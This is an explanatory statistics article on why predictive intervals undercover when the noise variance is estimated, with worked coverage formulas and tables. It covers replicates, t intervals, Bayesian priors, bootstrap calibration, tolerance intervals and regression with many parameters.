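# Why predictive intervals undercover when the noise variance is estimated, and what fixing that variance changes

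## What a 95% predictive interval promises

A predictive interval, or prediction interval, is a range computed from existing data that should contain a new observation with a stated probability, most often 95%. Hospitals use them to set normal ranges for blood tests, and forecasters use them to put limits around next year's sales. Ronald Fisher worked out the interval for normally distributed data in 1935. Tian, Nordman and Meeker (2020), in *Methods to Compute Prediction Intervals*, trace the name to a 1953 paper by Proschan, who noted that "confidence interval" generally refers to population parameters.

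In practice, a 95% predictive interval often contains far fewer than 95% of new observations. A common cause is the way the analyst obtained the measurement noise variance used to calculate the interval.

### A prediction plus noise

The models in question have the form y = f(x) + ε, where x is the known inputs, f(x) is the value the model predicts, and ε is noise that averages zero and scatters the observations around f(x). The noise variance is σ², and its square root σ is the noise standard deviation. The analyst sets the parameters of f, such as the slope of a line, by fitting the model to data.

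Noise in this sense is everything that affects the observation but is not in the model, not only instrument error. What counts as noise therefore depends on the model. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, give the example of a die roll, which is random in a model that omits the details of the throw and deterministic in a model that includes them.

Intervals can have three different targets. A confidence interval is for a parameter. A second kind of interval is for the noise-free quantity f(x), such as the average blood pressure of all fifty-year-olds. A predictive interval is for a new observation, such as the blood pressure of the next fifty-year-old, and it has to be wider than the second kind because individuals differ from the average. In meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, however, a "prediction interval" is usually for the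 true effect in a new study and leaves out the error of measuring it, as in *Frequentist prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis via confidence-distribution propagation* (2026).

An example in JCGM (2008), the international guide to stating measurement uncertainty, shows how much the target matters. It lists twenty illustrative temperature readings from a normal distribution with mean 100 °C and standard deviation 1.5 °C. The readings average 100.145 °C, with a standard deviation of 1.489 °C. Dividing that by √20 gives the standard error of the average, 0.333 °C. A normal distribution has 95% of its probability within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean, so the 95% confidence interval for the mean temperature is 100.145 ± 1.96 × 0.333, or 99.49 to 100.80 °C. The predictive interval for one more reading is 97.15 to 103.14 °C. Student's t correction, which allows for the estimated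 standard deviation, would widen both intervals a little. Under the true distribution, the confidence interval would hold 34% of further readings and the predictive interval would hold 95%.

### Coverage, on average and for one fitted model

Coverage is the share of new observations that fall inside their intervals. The nominal level is the share the analyst says should fall inside, here 95%. Undercoverage means the actual share is lower. Tian and colleagues call a method exact if its coverage equals the nominal level whatever the true parameters are, and conservative if its coverage is at least that high.

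The observations used for fitting are a poor test of coverage because the fit has already adjusted to them. Analysts therefore keep some observations, called held-out data, out of the fitting and use them only to test predictions.

Coverage also has two meanings. The usual theoretical guarantee is an average over many imagined repetitions, each with a fresh sample, a fresh fit and a fresh observation to predict. A person with one sample and one fitted model cares about the coverage of that model's intervals. *On Prediction and Tolerance Intervals for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2017) illustrates the difference with a method whose intervals contain 100% of new observations half the time and 90% the other half. That method is a valid 95% method, as is one whose intervals always contain 95%.

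The gap can be much larger than that. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (Bian and Barber, 2022) describes a worst case in which 95% of training samples lead to intervals that cover everything and the other 5% lead to intervals that cover nothing. Average coverage is 95%, but one user in twenty has a useless interval. Simulation studies can draw many training samples, and they mostly report average coverage. A test on held-out data from a single real dataset measures the coverage of the one model fitted to it.

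### The two parts of a prediction error

Write f̂(x) for the fitted prediction and y* for a new observation at x. The prediction error then splits in two:

y* − f̂(x) = ε* + (f(x) − f̂(x))

The first term is the noise in the new observation. The second is the error in the prediction that comes from not knowing the parameters exactly, or parameter uncertainty. The new noise has nothing to do with the old data, so the variances add:

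variance of the prediction error = σ² + variance of f̂(x)

If the fitted prediction is right on average, the expected squared prediction error is the noise variance σ² plus the variance of the fitted prediction. More data shrinks the second part towards zero but does not change σ², so a predictive interval never narrows to a point the way a confidence interval does.

*Prediction Limits*, from the US standards agency NIST, multiplies the standard deviation of n old readings of one quantity by √(1/n + 1/m) to predict the average of m new ones. The 1/n is parameter uncertainty and the 1/m is fresh noise. For a single new reading, m is 1, and the noise dominates once n is more than a handful. The two parts also add when the noise variance changes with the inputs. *Scalable Heteroskedastic Gaussian Process Models for Large Inhomogeneous Datasets* (2026) adds a separate noise variance at each new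 input.

A plug-in interval uses the formula for known parameters with estimates in their place. It accounts for the noise but ignores the error in the estimates, including the error in the noise variance if that is estimated too. Tian and colleagues report that the resulting coverage error is proportional to 1/n under standard conditions, so it shrinks as the sample grows.

### Fixing the noise variance

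An estimated noise variance comes from the same data as the rest of the model, usually from the residuals, which are the gaps between the observations and the fitted values. If the model fits the noise, the residuals shrink, and so does the estimate. The analyst chooses a fixed noise variance before fitting, so the fit cannot change it. There are four common ways to choose it.

One way to find the noise variance is to take replicate measurements, which measure the same thing several times under the same conditions. Their scatter shows the noise without any model of how y depends on x. For a well-understood measurement process, JCGM recommends pooling the variance from many earlier series. A replicate variance is still an estimate. For normal data, JCGM puts the uncertainty of the standard deviation at 24% with ten readings and 10% with fifty. Replicates under identical conditions also miss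 whatever varies between days or operators, so JCGM advises varying all relevant conditions as far as is practical.

An instrument's specification or calibration certificate is another source. Some state the uncertainty as a multiple of the standard deviation. JCGM cites a certificate for a one-kilogram mass that gives an uncertainty of 240 µg "at the three standard deviation level", so the standard deviation is 80 µg. Others give only limits, and the standard deviation then depends on the distribution the analyst assumes within them. For a digital voltmeter with limits of ±15 µV, JCGM treats every value within the limits as equally likely and gets 8.7 µV. Under the alternatives in NIST's *Type B Evaluation of Standard Uncertainty*, the same limits would give 6.1 µV for a triangular distribution and 5 µV for a normal one. Such limits may also describe a constant offset, which is the same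 in every reading and so adds nothing to the scatter.

The third source is assumption. In an example from JCGM's guide, a machinist judges that a part has an even chance of measuring between 10.07 and 10.15 mm, which for a normal distribution implies a standard deviation of about 0.06 mm. Both JCGM and NIST say that a sound judgement can be as reliable as a handful of repeated readings.

Finally, the analyst can set the noise variance to zero and treat every observation as exact. This is reasonable for the output of a deterministic computer program. For noisy measurements, the interval then reflects only parameter uncertainty and leaves out the noise, which is the larger part of the prediction error.

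### From interval width to coverage

The effect of a wrong variance on coverage follows from one ratio. Let s be the standard deviation the interval uses and d the true standard deviation of the prediction error. The width ratio is r = s/d. Suppose the errors are normal and centred on zero. The interval is the prediction plus or minus 1.96s, so it contains the new observation when the error is no larger than 1.96s in either direction. Dividing by d, this means that a standard normal variable lies between −1.96r and 1.96r. With Φ for the normal distribution function, the probability of a value at or below a given point, the result is

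coverage = Φ(1.96r) − Φ(−1.96r) = 2Φ(1.96r) − 1

| Width ratio r | Variance used ÷ true variance | Coverage of a nominal 95% interval | Misses per 1,000 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 38% | 624 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 327 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 88% | 117 |
| 1 | 1 | 95% | 50 |
| 1.25 | 1.56 | 98.6% | 14 |

The temperature readings can be used to check the formula. With the noise variance set to zero, the interval accounts only for the 0.333 °C standard error, while the true prediction error is about 1.54 °C. That makes r about 0.22 and coverage 33%, close to the 34% found directly for the confidence interval, which is the same interval. The formula also shows that a plug-in interval loses little coverage in so simple a model. If σ is known exactly and the interval leaves out only the error in the average, coverage is 94.4% for twenty readings and 92.6% for five.

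The same formula holds for confidence intervals if r is the reported standard error divided by the true one. *Least-false Cox coefficients under affine follow-up contamination* (2026) uses it for a regression model of survival times in which contaminated follow-up data make the reported standard error too small. At two levels of contamination, the formula predicts coverage of 91.1% and 85.3%. Simulations with 2,000 observations per dataset gave 91.2% and 85.0%. At the heavier level, coverage was still only 85.3% with 8,000 observations, because more data does not correct the ratio.

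A model can also overestimate the noise variance. In a test in *What Can a Gaussian Process Design Test* (2026), three shifted observations raised a flexible regression model's fitted noise variance to 0.0098, when the true value was 0.0025. If noise makes up most of the prediction error, r is about 2. The 95% intervals covered 100% of new observations, but they were much wider than necessary.

The formula does not account for predictions that are off-centre. If the average error is one true standard deviation, an interval of the right width covers only 83% of outcomes. *Cluster on the Subject, Not the Record* (2026) separates the effect of the offset from that of the width by shifting the intervals to remove the average error and recomputing coverage. For one method of estimating a treatment's effect on the rate of an event, nominal 95% confidence intervals covered 85.5% at the largest sample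 size. Shifting them raised coverage to 93.0%, so most of the shortfall came from the offset and only about two points from the width.

### Two routes to undercoverage

An estimated noise variance can be too small on average when the fit absorbs part of the noise. In the extreme case, a model with as many free parameters as observations can pass through every point, so the residuals and the estimated noise variance are both zero.

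The estimate can also be right on average and still produce undercoverage, because it varies from sample to sample. Intervals that are too narrow lose more coverage than intervals that are too wide gain. In the table, coverage falls by seven points when r goes from 1 to 0.8, but rises by less than four when r goes from 1 to 1.25. If half of all samples gave r = 0.76 and the other half gave r = 1.24, matching JCGM's 24% for ten readings, coverage would be 86.4% in the first half and 98.5% in the second, an average of 92.4%.

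Johnston (2025), in *Bayesian Estimation of Extreme Quantiles and the Exceedance Distribution for Paretian Tails*, proves a general version for one-sided limits. If the estimated limit is right on average and the distribution function is concave (it flattens as it rises), new observations exceed the limit too often. In Johnston's example, the data are exponentially distributed and one observation in 100 should exceed the limit. Maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameter values that make the observed data most probable, estimates this limit without bias. Yet an average of 1.22 in 100 new observations exceed the limit when it is estimated from 50 observations, and 1.11 in 100 when it is estimated from 100.

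Tian and colleagues derive both effects from a single expansion of the plug-in interval's coverage, where one term depends on the bias of the estimated parameters and another on their variance. Fixing the noise variance in advance keeps it from contributing to either effect, because the fit cannot shrink it and it does not vary between samples. But the fixed value can still be wrong. If the analyst sets the noise standard deviation to half its true value, and noise makes up nearly all of the prediction error, coverage is about 67% however large the sample.

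## Repeated measurements of one quantity

The simplest model predicts the same value for every reading. An analyst measures one quantity n times, assumes that the readings scatter normally around a fixed true value μ, and wants an interval for the next reading. The only unknowns are μ and the noise standard deviation σ. Intervals that use an estimated variance undercover even in this model, which has no flexible curve to fit the noise, and the shortfall has an exact formula.

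The estimate of μ is the average of the readings, x̄. The estimate of the noise variance is s², the sum of squared deviations from the average divided by n − 1. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n makes s² unbiased, which means that its average over many samples is σ². The nominal 95% interval for the next reading is then

x̄ ± 1.96 s√(1 + 1/n)

The 1/n term accounts for the error in x̄ as an estimate of the mean, so the interval's only remaining fault is that it treats s as if it were σ.

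### Exact coverage with an estimated variance

Divide the prediction error by the standard deviation the interval uses:

T = (y* − x̄) / (s√(1 + 1/n)) = Z / (s/σ)

Here Z is the prediction error divided by its true standard deviation, so it is standard normal. For normal readings, Z and s are independent, and the ratio T follows Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, the number of independent deviations that go into s. This distribution resembles the normal but has heavier tails, because a small s in the denominator makes the ratio large.

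The next reading falls inside the nominal 95% interval when T is between −1.96 and 1.96. The probability of this does not depend on μ or σ, so coverage depends only on n. For a nominal 99% interval, the limits are −2.576 and 2.576.

| Readings n | Coverage, nominal 95% | Coverage, nominal 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70% | 76% |
| 3 | 81% | 88% |
| 5 | 88% | 94% |
| 10 | 92% | 97% |
| 30 | 94% | 98.5% |

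With two readings, s is the gap between them divided by √2. If the two happen to agree closely, the interval is very narrow, and the next reading often falls outside it.

The relative error is larger at higher nominal levels. With ten readings, a nominal 95% interval misses 8.2% of new readings, 1.6 times the intended share, and a nominal 99% interval misses 3.0%, three times the intended share. *Maximum Likelihood and Calibrating Prior Prediction Reliability Bias Reference Charts* (2025) reports the same pattern from earlier simulations of many distributions. Plugging in estimated parameters understates the probability of extreme values, and the understatement grows as the sample shrinks and, in relative terms, as the value becomes more extreme. For exponential data, new observations exceed a fitted 1-in-100 limit about 2.3 times in 100 when the fit uses ten observations.

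### Why an unbiased variance is not enough

For a given s, the width ratio is s/σ, because the factor √(1 + 1/n) cancels. Coverage for that s, averaged over the possible values of x̄, is therefore 2Φ(1.96 s/σ) − 1. The next table applies this formula to samples of five readings, using the distribution of s for normal data.

| Position of the sample's s among all samples of five | s/σ | Coverage of the nominal 95% interval |
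|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 0.52 | 69% |
| 25th percentile | 0.69 | 83% |
| Median | 0.92 | 93% |
| 75th percentile | 1.16 | 98% |
| 90th percentile | 1.39 | 99.4% |

A sample with s² at the 25th percentile loses 12 points of coverage, while one at the 75th gains less than 3, so the average over all samples is 88%. The skew of s² also contributes to the undercoverage. A few very large values bring the average of s² up to σ², but 59% of samples of five give a value below σ².

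An estimator is unbiased if it equals the true parameter on average, whereas a predictive interval's coverage is how often it contains new observations. Jewson, Sweeting and Jewson (2025) therefore argue in *Reducing reliability bias in assessments of extreme weather risk using calibrating priors* that unbiased estimates are neither necessary nor sufficient for reliable predictions. They add that an analyst with real data can compare predictions with outcomes but can never compare an estimate with the true parameter.

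### Two common errors that narrow the interval further

Maximum likelihood divides the sum of squared deviations by n, not n − 1. With five readings, this shrinks the standard deviation by 11% and lowers coverage from 88% to 85%. Many analysts also leave out the 1/n term and use "average ± 1.96 standard deviations", which lowers coverage further to 82%.

All three losses shrink in proportion to 1/n. For large n, the variation in s lowers coverage by about 28/n percentage points, and the wrong divisor and the missing 1/n term lower it by about 11.5/n points each. The total is about 51/n, or one point at fifty readings. Correcting the divisor and restoring the 1/n term therefore removes a little under half of the shortfall. The rest remains until the interval also allows for the error in s.

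### Fixing the variance at a right or a wrong value

If the analyst knows σ from elsewhere, the interval x̄ ± 1.96σ√(1 + 1/n) has exactly 95% coverage for a new measurement at every n, including n = 1, where the variance cannot be estimated from the data.

If the fixed standard deviation is wrong, the interval's width is multiplied by the ratio of the fixed value to the true one. A value 10% too low gives a 95% interval 92% coverage. The plug-in interval also undercovers, so a somewhat wrong fixed value can still give coverage closer to 95%. The break-even point is the fixed value at which both intervals have the same coverage.

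| Readings n | Fixed standard deviation beats the plug-in until it is too low by |
|---|---|
| 2 | 47% |
| 3 | 33% |
| 5 | 21% |
| 10 | 11% |
| 30 | 4% |

These percentages are for the standard deviation. For the variance, a fixed value breaks even when it is 38% too low at five readings and 21% too low at ten. For larger samples, the tolerable error in the standard deviation is roughly 120% divided by n − 1, so with a hundred readings a fixed value 2% too low is worse than the estimate.

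For the voltmeter in JCGM's guide, if the analyst fixes the standard deviation at the triangular figure of 6.1 µV but the readings scatter normally with a standard deviation of 8.7 µV, the fixed value is 29% too low and coverage is 83%. Coverage would be lower with a standard deviation estimated from three readings and higher with one estimated from five.

More readings improve coverage only when the standard deviation is estimated. If the fixed value is 20% too low, the intervals using the fixed and estimated values both cover 88% at five readings. At thirty, the interval using the estimate covers 94%, while the one using the fixed value still covers 88%. The extra readings make x̄ more accurate, but they do not correct the fixed value unless the analyst compares it with the scatter of the readings. With thirty readings, that comparison would often expose the error, since s is then usually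 within about 13% of σ.

Fixing the standard deviation too high raises coverage above 95% but widens the interval. At twice the true value, the interval is twice as wide as it needs to be and misses about one new reading in ten thousand. An absurdly large fixed value would score best on coverage alone, so a fair comparison has to include width.

The analyst can also take the variance from a long earlier series and the average from the new readings. With fifty earlier readings and five new ones, the t distribution has 49 degrees of freedom instead of 4, and the nominal 95% interval covers 94.4%. This is why JCGM advises pooling variances for a well-understood process. The method assumes that the noise has not changed between the series. If it has, the pooled variance is wrong in the same way as any other incorrect fixed value.

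### Replacing 1.96 with the t quantile

The exact remedy follows from the distribution of T. The analyst replaces 1.96 with the value that a t variable with n − 1 degrees of freedom stays within 95% of the time:

x̄ ± t s√(1 + 1/n)

| Readings n | t multiplier | Average width compared with the interval for known σ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.71 | 5.2 times |
| 3 | 4.30 | 1.9 times |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.33 times |
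| 10 | 2.26 | 1.12 times |
| 30 | 2.05 | 1.03 times |

The t interval has exactly 95% coverage at every sample size if the readings are normal. The last column shows how much wider it is, on average, because σ is unknown. With five readings it is a third wider, so fixing the standard deviation anywhere between the true value and 33% above it gives at least 95% coverage and a narrower interval, on average, than the t method. With two readings the t interval is so wide that almost any sensible outside knowledge about the noise is worth using.

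For the twenty temperature readings in JCGM's example, replacing 1.96 with the t multiplier of 2.09 widens the interval from 97.15–103.14 °C to 96.95–103.34 °C. In that sample s was close to σ, so the narrower interval happened to be adequate. Over many samples of twenty, intervals that use 1.96 contain a new reading 93.5% of the time.

A reader who knows n and the formula used can also correct a published interval without the data, because the coverage of the uncorrected interval depends only on n. For five readings, the correction multiplies the half-width by 2.78/1.96, or 1.42.

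The method is called pivotal because T is a pivot, a quantity that combines the data and the new observation and whose distribution does not depend on any unknown parameter. Tian and colleagues sort interval methods into those that start from an exact or approximate pivot and those that start from a predictive distribution, which is a probability distribution for the new observation. The two groups overlap because the limits of any interval method, taken across all nominal levels, define a predictive distribution.

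The same review includes a method that needs no estimate of the noise variance and no assumption of normality. If the readings are independent draws from any continuous distribution, the next one falls between the smallest and largest of n readings with probability (n − 1)/(n + 1). That probability is exactly 95% with 39 readings but only 67% with five, so at small n the t interval relies heavily on the normal assumption, and the analyst needs some reason to believe it.

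### Averaging over a posterior for the variance

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the parameters before seeing the data, and uses the data to update it to a posterior. The predictive distribution averages the model's distributions for a new observation, weighted by the posterior, so it includes the possibility that the noise standard deviation σ is much larger than its sample estimate s.

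For normal readings, a prior density for μ and σ proportional to 1/σ is flat in μ and log σ, so it gives values of σ from 1 to 10 the same total weight as values from 10 to 100. Under this prior, the next reading, given σ and the data, is normal with mean x̄ and variance σ²(1 + 1/n). Averaging this distribution over the posterior for σ gives a t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, centre x̄ and scale s√(1 + 1/n). The 95% predictive interval is therefore identical to the t interval.

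Other priors that seem just as neutral give different intervals. *Objective Priors* (2011) describes a second candidate, 1/σ², which comes from Harold Jeffreys's general rule for building priors from the model. It leads to a t distribution with n degrees of freedom and a smaller scale, and its nominal 95% interval has 91.7% coverage at five readings. A prior that is flat in σ gives n − 2 degrees of freedom and overcovers, with 97.9% coverage at five readings. All three intervals converge as n grows.

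The prior 1/σ works because of how it relates to changes of units. Changing from Celsius to Fahrenheit shifts and rescales every reading, and 1/σ is the right Haar prior for the group of such changes. *On predictive probability matching priors* (2008) explains that whenever a model has a suitable group of this kind, its right Haar prior gives exact coverage for all prediction regions that are invariant under the group. Tian and colleagues prove exact coverage for upper prediction limits in distributions defined by a location and a scale, which include the normal and logistic distributions.

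When a model lacks that structure, there may be no prior that gives the right coverage at every nominal level. Sweeting and Jewson (2026), in *The predictive discrepancy*, choose the prior that minimizes the average coverage error, which for location-scale models is 1/σ. One of their harder examples is a normal distribution whose mean and variance are the same unknown number. Jeffreys' prior is the best available there, and with fifty observations its coverage error is below half a percentage point at every level. For a prior that gives accurate intervals for the parameter, the corresponding bound is 8.5 points, and Sweeting and Jewson conclude that its predictions would be very poorly calibrated.

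### Bootstrap calibration

The third remedy uses simulation to measure how far the plug-in interval's coverage falls short, then raises its nominal level to compensate. Beran proposed it in 1990. The following steps give an upper limit that 97.5% of new readings should stay below.

1. Generate n artificial readings from the fitted normal distribution.
2. Fit a new normal distribution to the artificial readings.
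3. Generate one further reading from the original fitted distribution.
4. Record the probability that the refitted distribution gives to values at or below that reading.
5. Repeat this thousands of times and take the 97.5th percentile of the recorded probabilities. Use that figure in place of 97.5% when reading the limit off the original fitted distribution.

If the plug-in method were exact, the percentile in the last step would be 97.5%. For five readings and a maximum likelihood fit, it is 99.97%. Treating the lower limit the same way gives an interval with a nominal plug-in level of 99.93% and actual coverage of 95%. For normal readings, this interval is the t interval again, apart from simulation error.

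The method needs no formula for the distribution of T, so it extends to models where none is known. In simulations with gamma-distributed data, which are positive and skewed, Tian and colleagues find that its coverage is close to nominal even in small samples and better than that of the alternatives they tried.

A simpler, "direct" bootstrap refits the model to many artificial samples and averages the resulting predictive distributions. Although this resembles the Bayesian average, Tian and colleagues show that its coverage error has the same order as the plug-in interval's, and they recommend against it. The method fails in the normal case because two effects cancel. The averages of the artificial samples scatter around x̄, which adds 1/n of the fitted variance to the predictive distribution. But the maximum likelihood variances of those samples are on average smaller than the fitted variance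 by the same amount, so the predictive distribution has exactly the same variance as the plug-in distribution.

The direct version also uses the simulated error in the wrong direction. If refitting typically gives a standard deviation 10% below the one used to simulate the data, the original estimate is probably also about 10% below the truth, and the interval should widen. For location-scale models, a corrected version multiplies the original estimate by the ratio of the original to the refitted standard deviation, so a low refit gives a larger σ. This version gives the same intervals as Beran's calibration.

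### The order-1/n error in other models

The t distribution is specific to normal data, but the plug-in interval's coverage error is generally about c/n, where c depends on the model and the nominal level. Beran's calibration reduces this to order 1/n², so doubling the sample roughly quarters the error instead of halving it.

For some models, the analyst can correct the interval without simulation by deriving c from the bias and variance of the estimates and raising the nominal level by c/n. For ten normal readings, the first-order shortfall is 28/9, or 3.1 points, so the nominal level rises from 95% to 98.1%. The plug-in interval then covers about 95.6%, compared with 91.8% without the correction. However, Tian and colleagues note that c usually has no closed formula. *The Asymptotic Efficiency of Improved Prediction Intervals* (2009) studies a related correction by Barndorff-Nielsen and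 Cox, which adjusts the prediction limit directly.

A small error of order 1/n in the coverage can be a large relative error in the risk of an extreme event. Jewson and colleagues fitted the generalised extreme value distribution, a three-parameter model that climate scientists use for yearly maxima, to simulated records of fifty years. New values exceeded the fitted 200-year level in more than 1 year in 100, over twice the stated rate, though the coverage error was only about half a percentage point. A thousand flood defences, each built to fail once in 200 years on such estimates, would have more than ten failures a year instead of five. This distribution has no right Haar prior, so they looked for an approximate one and found a prior that greatly reduced the bias.

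The 1/n rule also has exceptions when the analyst predicts an average or a count. For the average of m new readings, the true error variance is σ²(1/n + 1/m), so an interval that leaves out the 1/n has the right width only if m is much smaller than n. If m equals n, the interval is 0.71 times the correct width and its coverage is 83%, even with a million readings and σ known exactly. Tian and colleagues give the same warning for predicting the number of successes in m future trials from n past ones.

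*Predicting the Number of Future Events* (2020) examines a related case, predicting how many units still under observation will fail in the next period. The plug-in interval's coverage stays wrong there however many units the data include. Beran's proof assumes a regular prediction problem, so it does not directly cover this one, but Tian and colleagues report that bootstrap methods designed for it do reach the nominal level in large samples.

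### Tolerance intervals and the sample in hand

The t interval covers 95% on average over samples, but for samples of five, it covers less than 95% whenever s is below 71% of σ, which happens in 26% of samples. In the worst tenth of samples, its coverage is below 85%.

Someone who will use one interval for thousands of future readings may want more than good average coverage across samples. A tolerance interval contains at least a stated share of the population with a stated confidence, such as at least 95% of all future readings in 95% of samples. The confidence level limits the chance of drawing a sample whose interval covers too little of the population.

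The guarantee makes the interval much wider when n is small. For normally distributed readings, the interval is x̄ ± ks, where k replaces the t multiplier times √(1 + 1/n).

| Readings n | k for a 95% predictive interval | k for 95% of the population with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.0 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| 30 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 2.2 |

For the twenty temperature readings, the tolerance interval runs from about 96 to 104 °C, and the predictive interval from 97 to 103 °C. In 1941, while working on tolerance limits, Samuel Wilks arrived at Fisher's prediction formula and described limits that include a given share of the population "on the average". Statisticians later named this a β-expectation tolerance interval, which is the same as a predictive interval.

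Most of the variation in coverage between samples comes from s. If the variance is fixed at its true value, coverage varies only with the error in x̄. For samples of five, the interval x̄ ± 1.96σ√(1 + 1/n) then covers at least 89% of future readings in 95% of samples, whereas a tenth of the intervals that use s and 1.96 cover less than 69%. Fixing the variance correctly therefore improves typical coverage and removes most of the risk of very low coverage.

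## Regression with many parameters, from least squares to neural networks

Predictive intervals from a regression on many inputs have the same faults as those for repeated readings, on a larger scale. With p fitted parameters, dividing the residual sum of squares by n and leaving out the parameter term each lower coverage by about 11.5p/n points when p is small compared with n, and by more when it is not. Extra observations do not help if p grows in proportion to n, so the ratio κ = p/n matters more than n.

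### Residuals shrink while prediction errors grow

Least squares chooses the p coefficients of a linear model that minimise the sum of squared residuals. For normal noise this is also the maximum likelihood fit. How much the fitted value at an input x varies from sample to sample depends on a quantity called the leverage:

h(x) = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x

Here X is the table of training inputs, with one row per observation. The variance of the fitted value is σ²h(x), so unusual inputs have high leverage. It acts on old and new observations in opposite directions:

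variance of the residual at a training input = σ²(1 − h)

variance of the error for a new observation = σ²(1 + h)

At a training input, the fit has shifted towards the observation and its noise, so the residual is smaller than the noise. A new observation had no part in the fit, so the variance of its prediction error is the noise variance plus the variance of the fit.

The average leverage over the n training inputs is exactly p/n, which is κ. The maximum likelihood estimate of the noise variance is the average squared residual, so its expected value is (1 − κ)σ². The noise in n observations has n independent components, and fitting p free coefficients removes p of them from the residuals, leaving n − p degrees of freedom.

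New inputs usually have higher leverage than the training inputs, because they can lie in directions that the training data cover thinly. For normally distributed inputs, their average leverage is p/(n − p − 1). *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (2026) restates this classical result as an exact formula for the excess prediction error. The average is close to κ/(1 − κ), so the error variance on new data is about σ²/(1 − κ). *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression* (2017) proves, without assuming normal inputs or a correct linear model, that the average error of least squares at new inputs is at least as large as its average error on fresh observations at the old inputs. For normal inputs at κ = 0.5, the error variance is about 2σ² at new inputs and 1.5σ² at the old ones.

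The simplest plug-in interval uses the average squared residual as its variance and has no term for parameter uncertainty. Its variance is (1 − κ)σ² and the true error variance is σ²/(1 − κ), so the width ratio, the square root of the first divided by the second, is 1 − κ. The table applies the coverage formula to a regression with 1,000 observations, with variances given as multiples of σ².

| Parameters | κ | Average squared residual | Error variance on new data | Coverage: maximum likelihood variance, no parameter term | Coverage: true variance, no parameter term | Coverage: true variance and parameter term |
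|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 88% | 92% | 95% |
| 500 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 67% | 83% | 95% |
| 800 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 5 | 30% | 62% | 95% |

When a linear model with 500 parameters is fitted to 1,000 observations, a third of new observations fall outside a nominal 95% interval, even though the model is correct and the noise is normal.

### How much of the shortfall a fixed variance repairs

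Each of the two faults multiplies the width ratio by √(1 − κ). Fixing the noise variance at its true value corrects the variance but still omits the parameter term. This recovers about half of the lost coverage, 16 of 28 points at κ = 0.5 and 31 of 65 at κ = 0.8. Keeping the maximum likelihood variance and adding the parameter term, h(x) times that variance, gives the same coverage of 92%, 83% and 62%.

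In least squares, however, the analyst can correct the variance estimate without outside information by dividing the sum of squared residuals by n − p instead of n. With 1,000 observations and 500 parameters, the corrected estimate has 500 degrees of freedom and varies so little that it gives better coverage than a fixed standard deviation only 1% too low. Fixing the variance in advance helps more when few degrees of freedom remain. With 100 observations and 95 parameters, five remain, and a nominal 95% interval covers only 89%, even with the right divisor and the term for parameter uncertainty. Replacing the normal quantile with the t quantile restores 95% coverage.

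As with repeated readings, an interval with the noise standard deviation fixed at a wrong value can still cover better than the plug-in interval. With the parameter term included, fixing it 20% too low gives 88% coverage at every κ, whereas the plug-in interval's coverage drops below 88% once κ passes 0.2.

Leaving out one observation at a time corrects both faults. The analyst refits the model without observation i and records the error in predicting it. Least squares requires no refitting, because this error equals the ordinary residual divided by 1 − h, where h is the leverage of observation i. The error's variance is σ²/(1 − h), which matches the error variance on new data when the leverage is near κ. Steinberger and Leeb (2016), in *Leave-one-out prediction intervals in linear regression models with many variables*, show that intervals built from these errors reach their nominal level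 in large samples, conditional on the training sample, under weak assumptions about the noise. The result also covers other linear predictors, including the lasso, which shrinks some coefficients to zero. *Conditional predictive inference for stable algorithms* (2018) extends it to a wider class of methods and notes that intervals built the same way from ordinary residuals are in general invalid when there are many parameters.

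A fixed noise variance can also help estimate the error on new data. *Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression* (2021) writes this error as the training error, plus a term for bias, plus 2σ²/n times a count of degrees of freedom. When the linear model is correct, the bias term vanishes and the formulas above imply an average count of about 1.5p at κ = 0.5 and 3p at κ = 0.8. An analyst who knows σ² from replicates can therefore calculate the full prediction error from the training error if they also know how many parameters the fit effectively used, but that number is rarely available for a neural network.

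### Quantile regression estimates no variance and still undercovers

One way to try to avoid the problem is to fit the limits of the interval directly by quantile regression, without estimating a noise variance. To find the line that 90% of observations should stay below, quantile regression assigns a loss of 0.9 for each unit by which an observation lies above the line and 0.1 for each unit below. The line with the lowest average loss over the whole population is the true 90% limit.

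Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation*, worked out the coverage of such a line when the true limit is linear and the inputs are normal. For a nominal level α above one half and a small ratio κ of input variables to observations, coverage is roughly

α − (α − ½)κ

whatever the distribution of the noise. With α = 0.9 and ten observations per input, 86% of new observations fall below the supposed 90% limit. For normal noise, least squares does better at the same κ. A one-sided 90% limit from the maximum likelihood variance, without a parameter term, covers 87.6%.

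Errors in the slopes cause the undercoverage. They make the fitted limit too low at some inputs and too high at others, and it loses more coverage where it is too low than it gains where it is too high. With normal noise, the true 90% limit lies 1.28 standard deviations above the centre. If the fitted limit is half a standard deviation too high at half of the inputs and half a standard deviation too low at the rest, it covers 96.3% and 78.3% respectively, an average of 87.3%. The same asymmetry explains why a varying s lowers coverage for repeated readings. Bai and colleagues prove that slope errors lower coverage for a broad class of symmetric, single-peaked noise distributions. An error in the intercept can raise or lower coverage, but with normal noise it lowers it.

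Their simulations with 100 inputs match the theory closely. On real data they fitted one-sided 90% limits with a linear model and two small neural networks, which are chains of linear steps and simple nonlinear functions with many adjustable weights.

| Dataset | Inputs | Training observations | Linear model | Network, 64 units per layer | Network, 512 units per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime rates by community | 100 | 1,599 | 88.6% | 76.5% | 63.1% |
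| Student achievement | 39 | 1,728 | 89.5% | 83.1% | 69.7% |
| Medical spending (panel 21) | 139 | 12,524 | 90.0% | 83.8% | 73.1% |
| Bike rentals | 18 | 8,708 | 89.6% | 88.8% | 87.7% |

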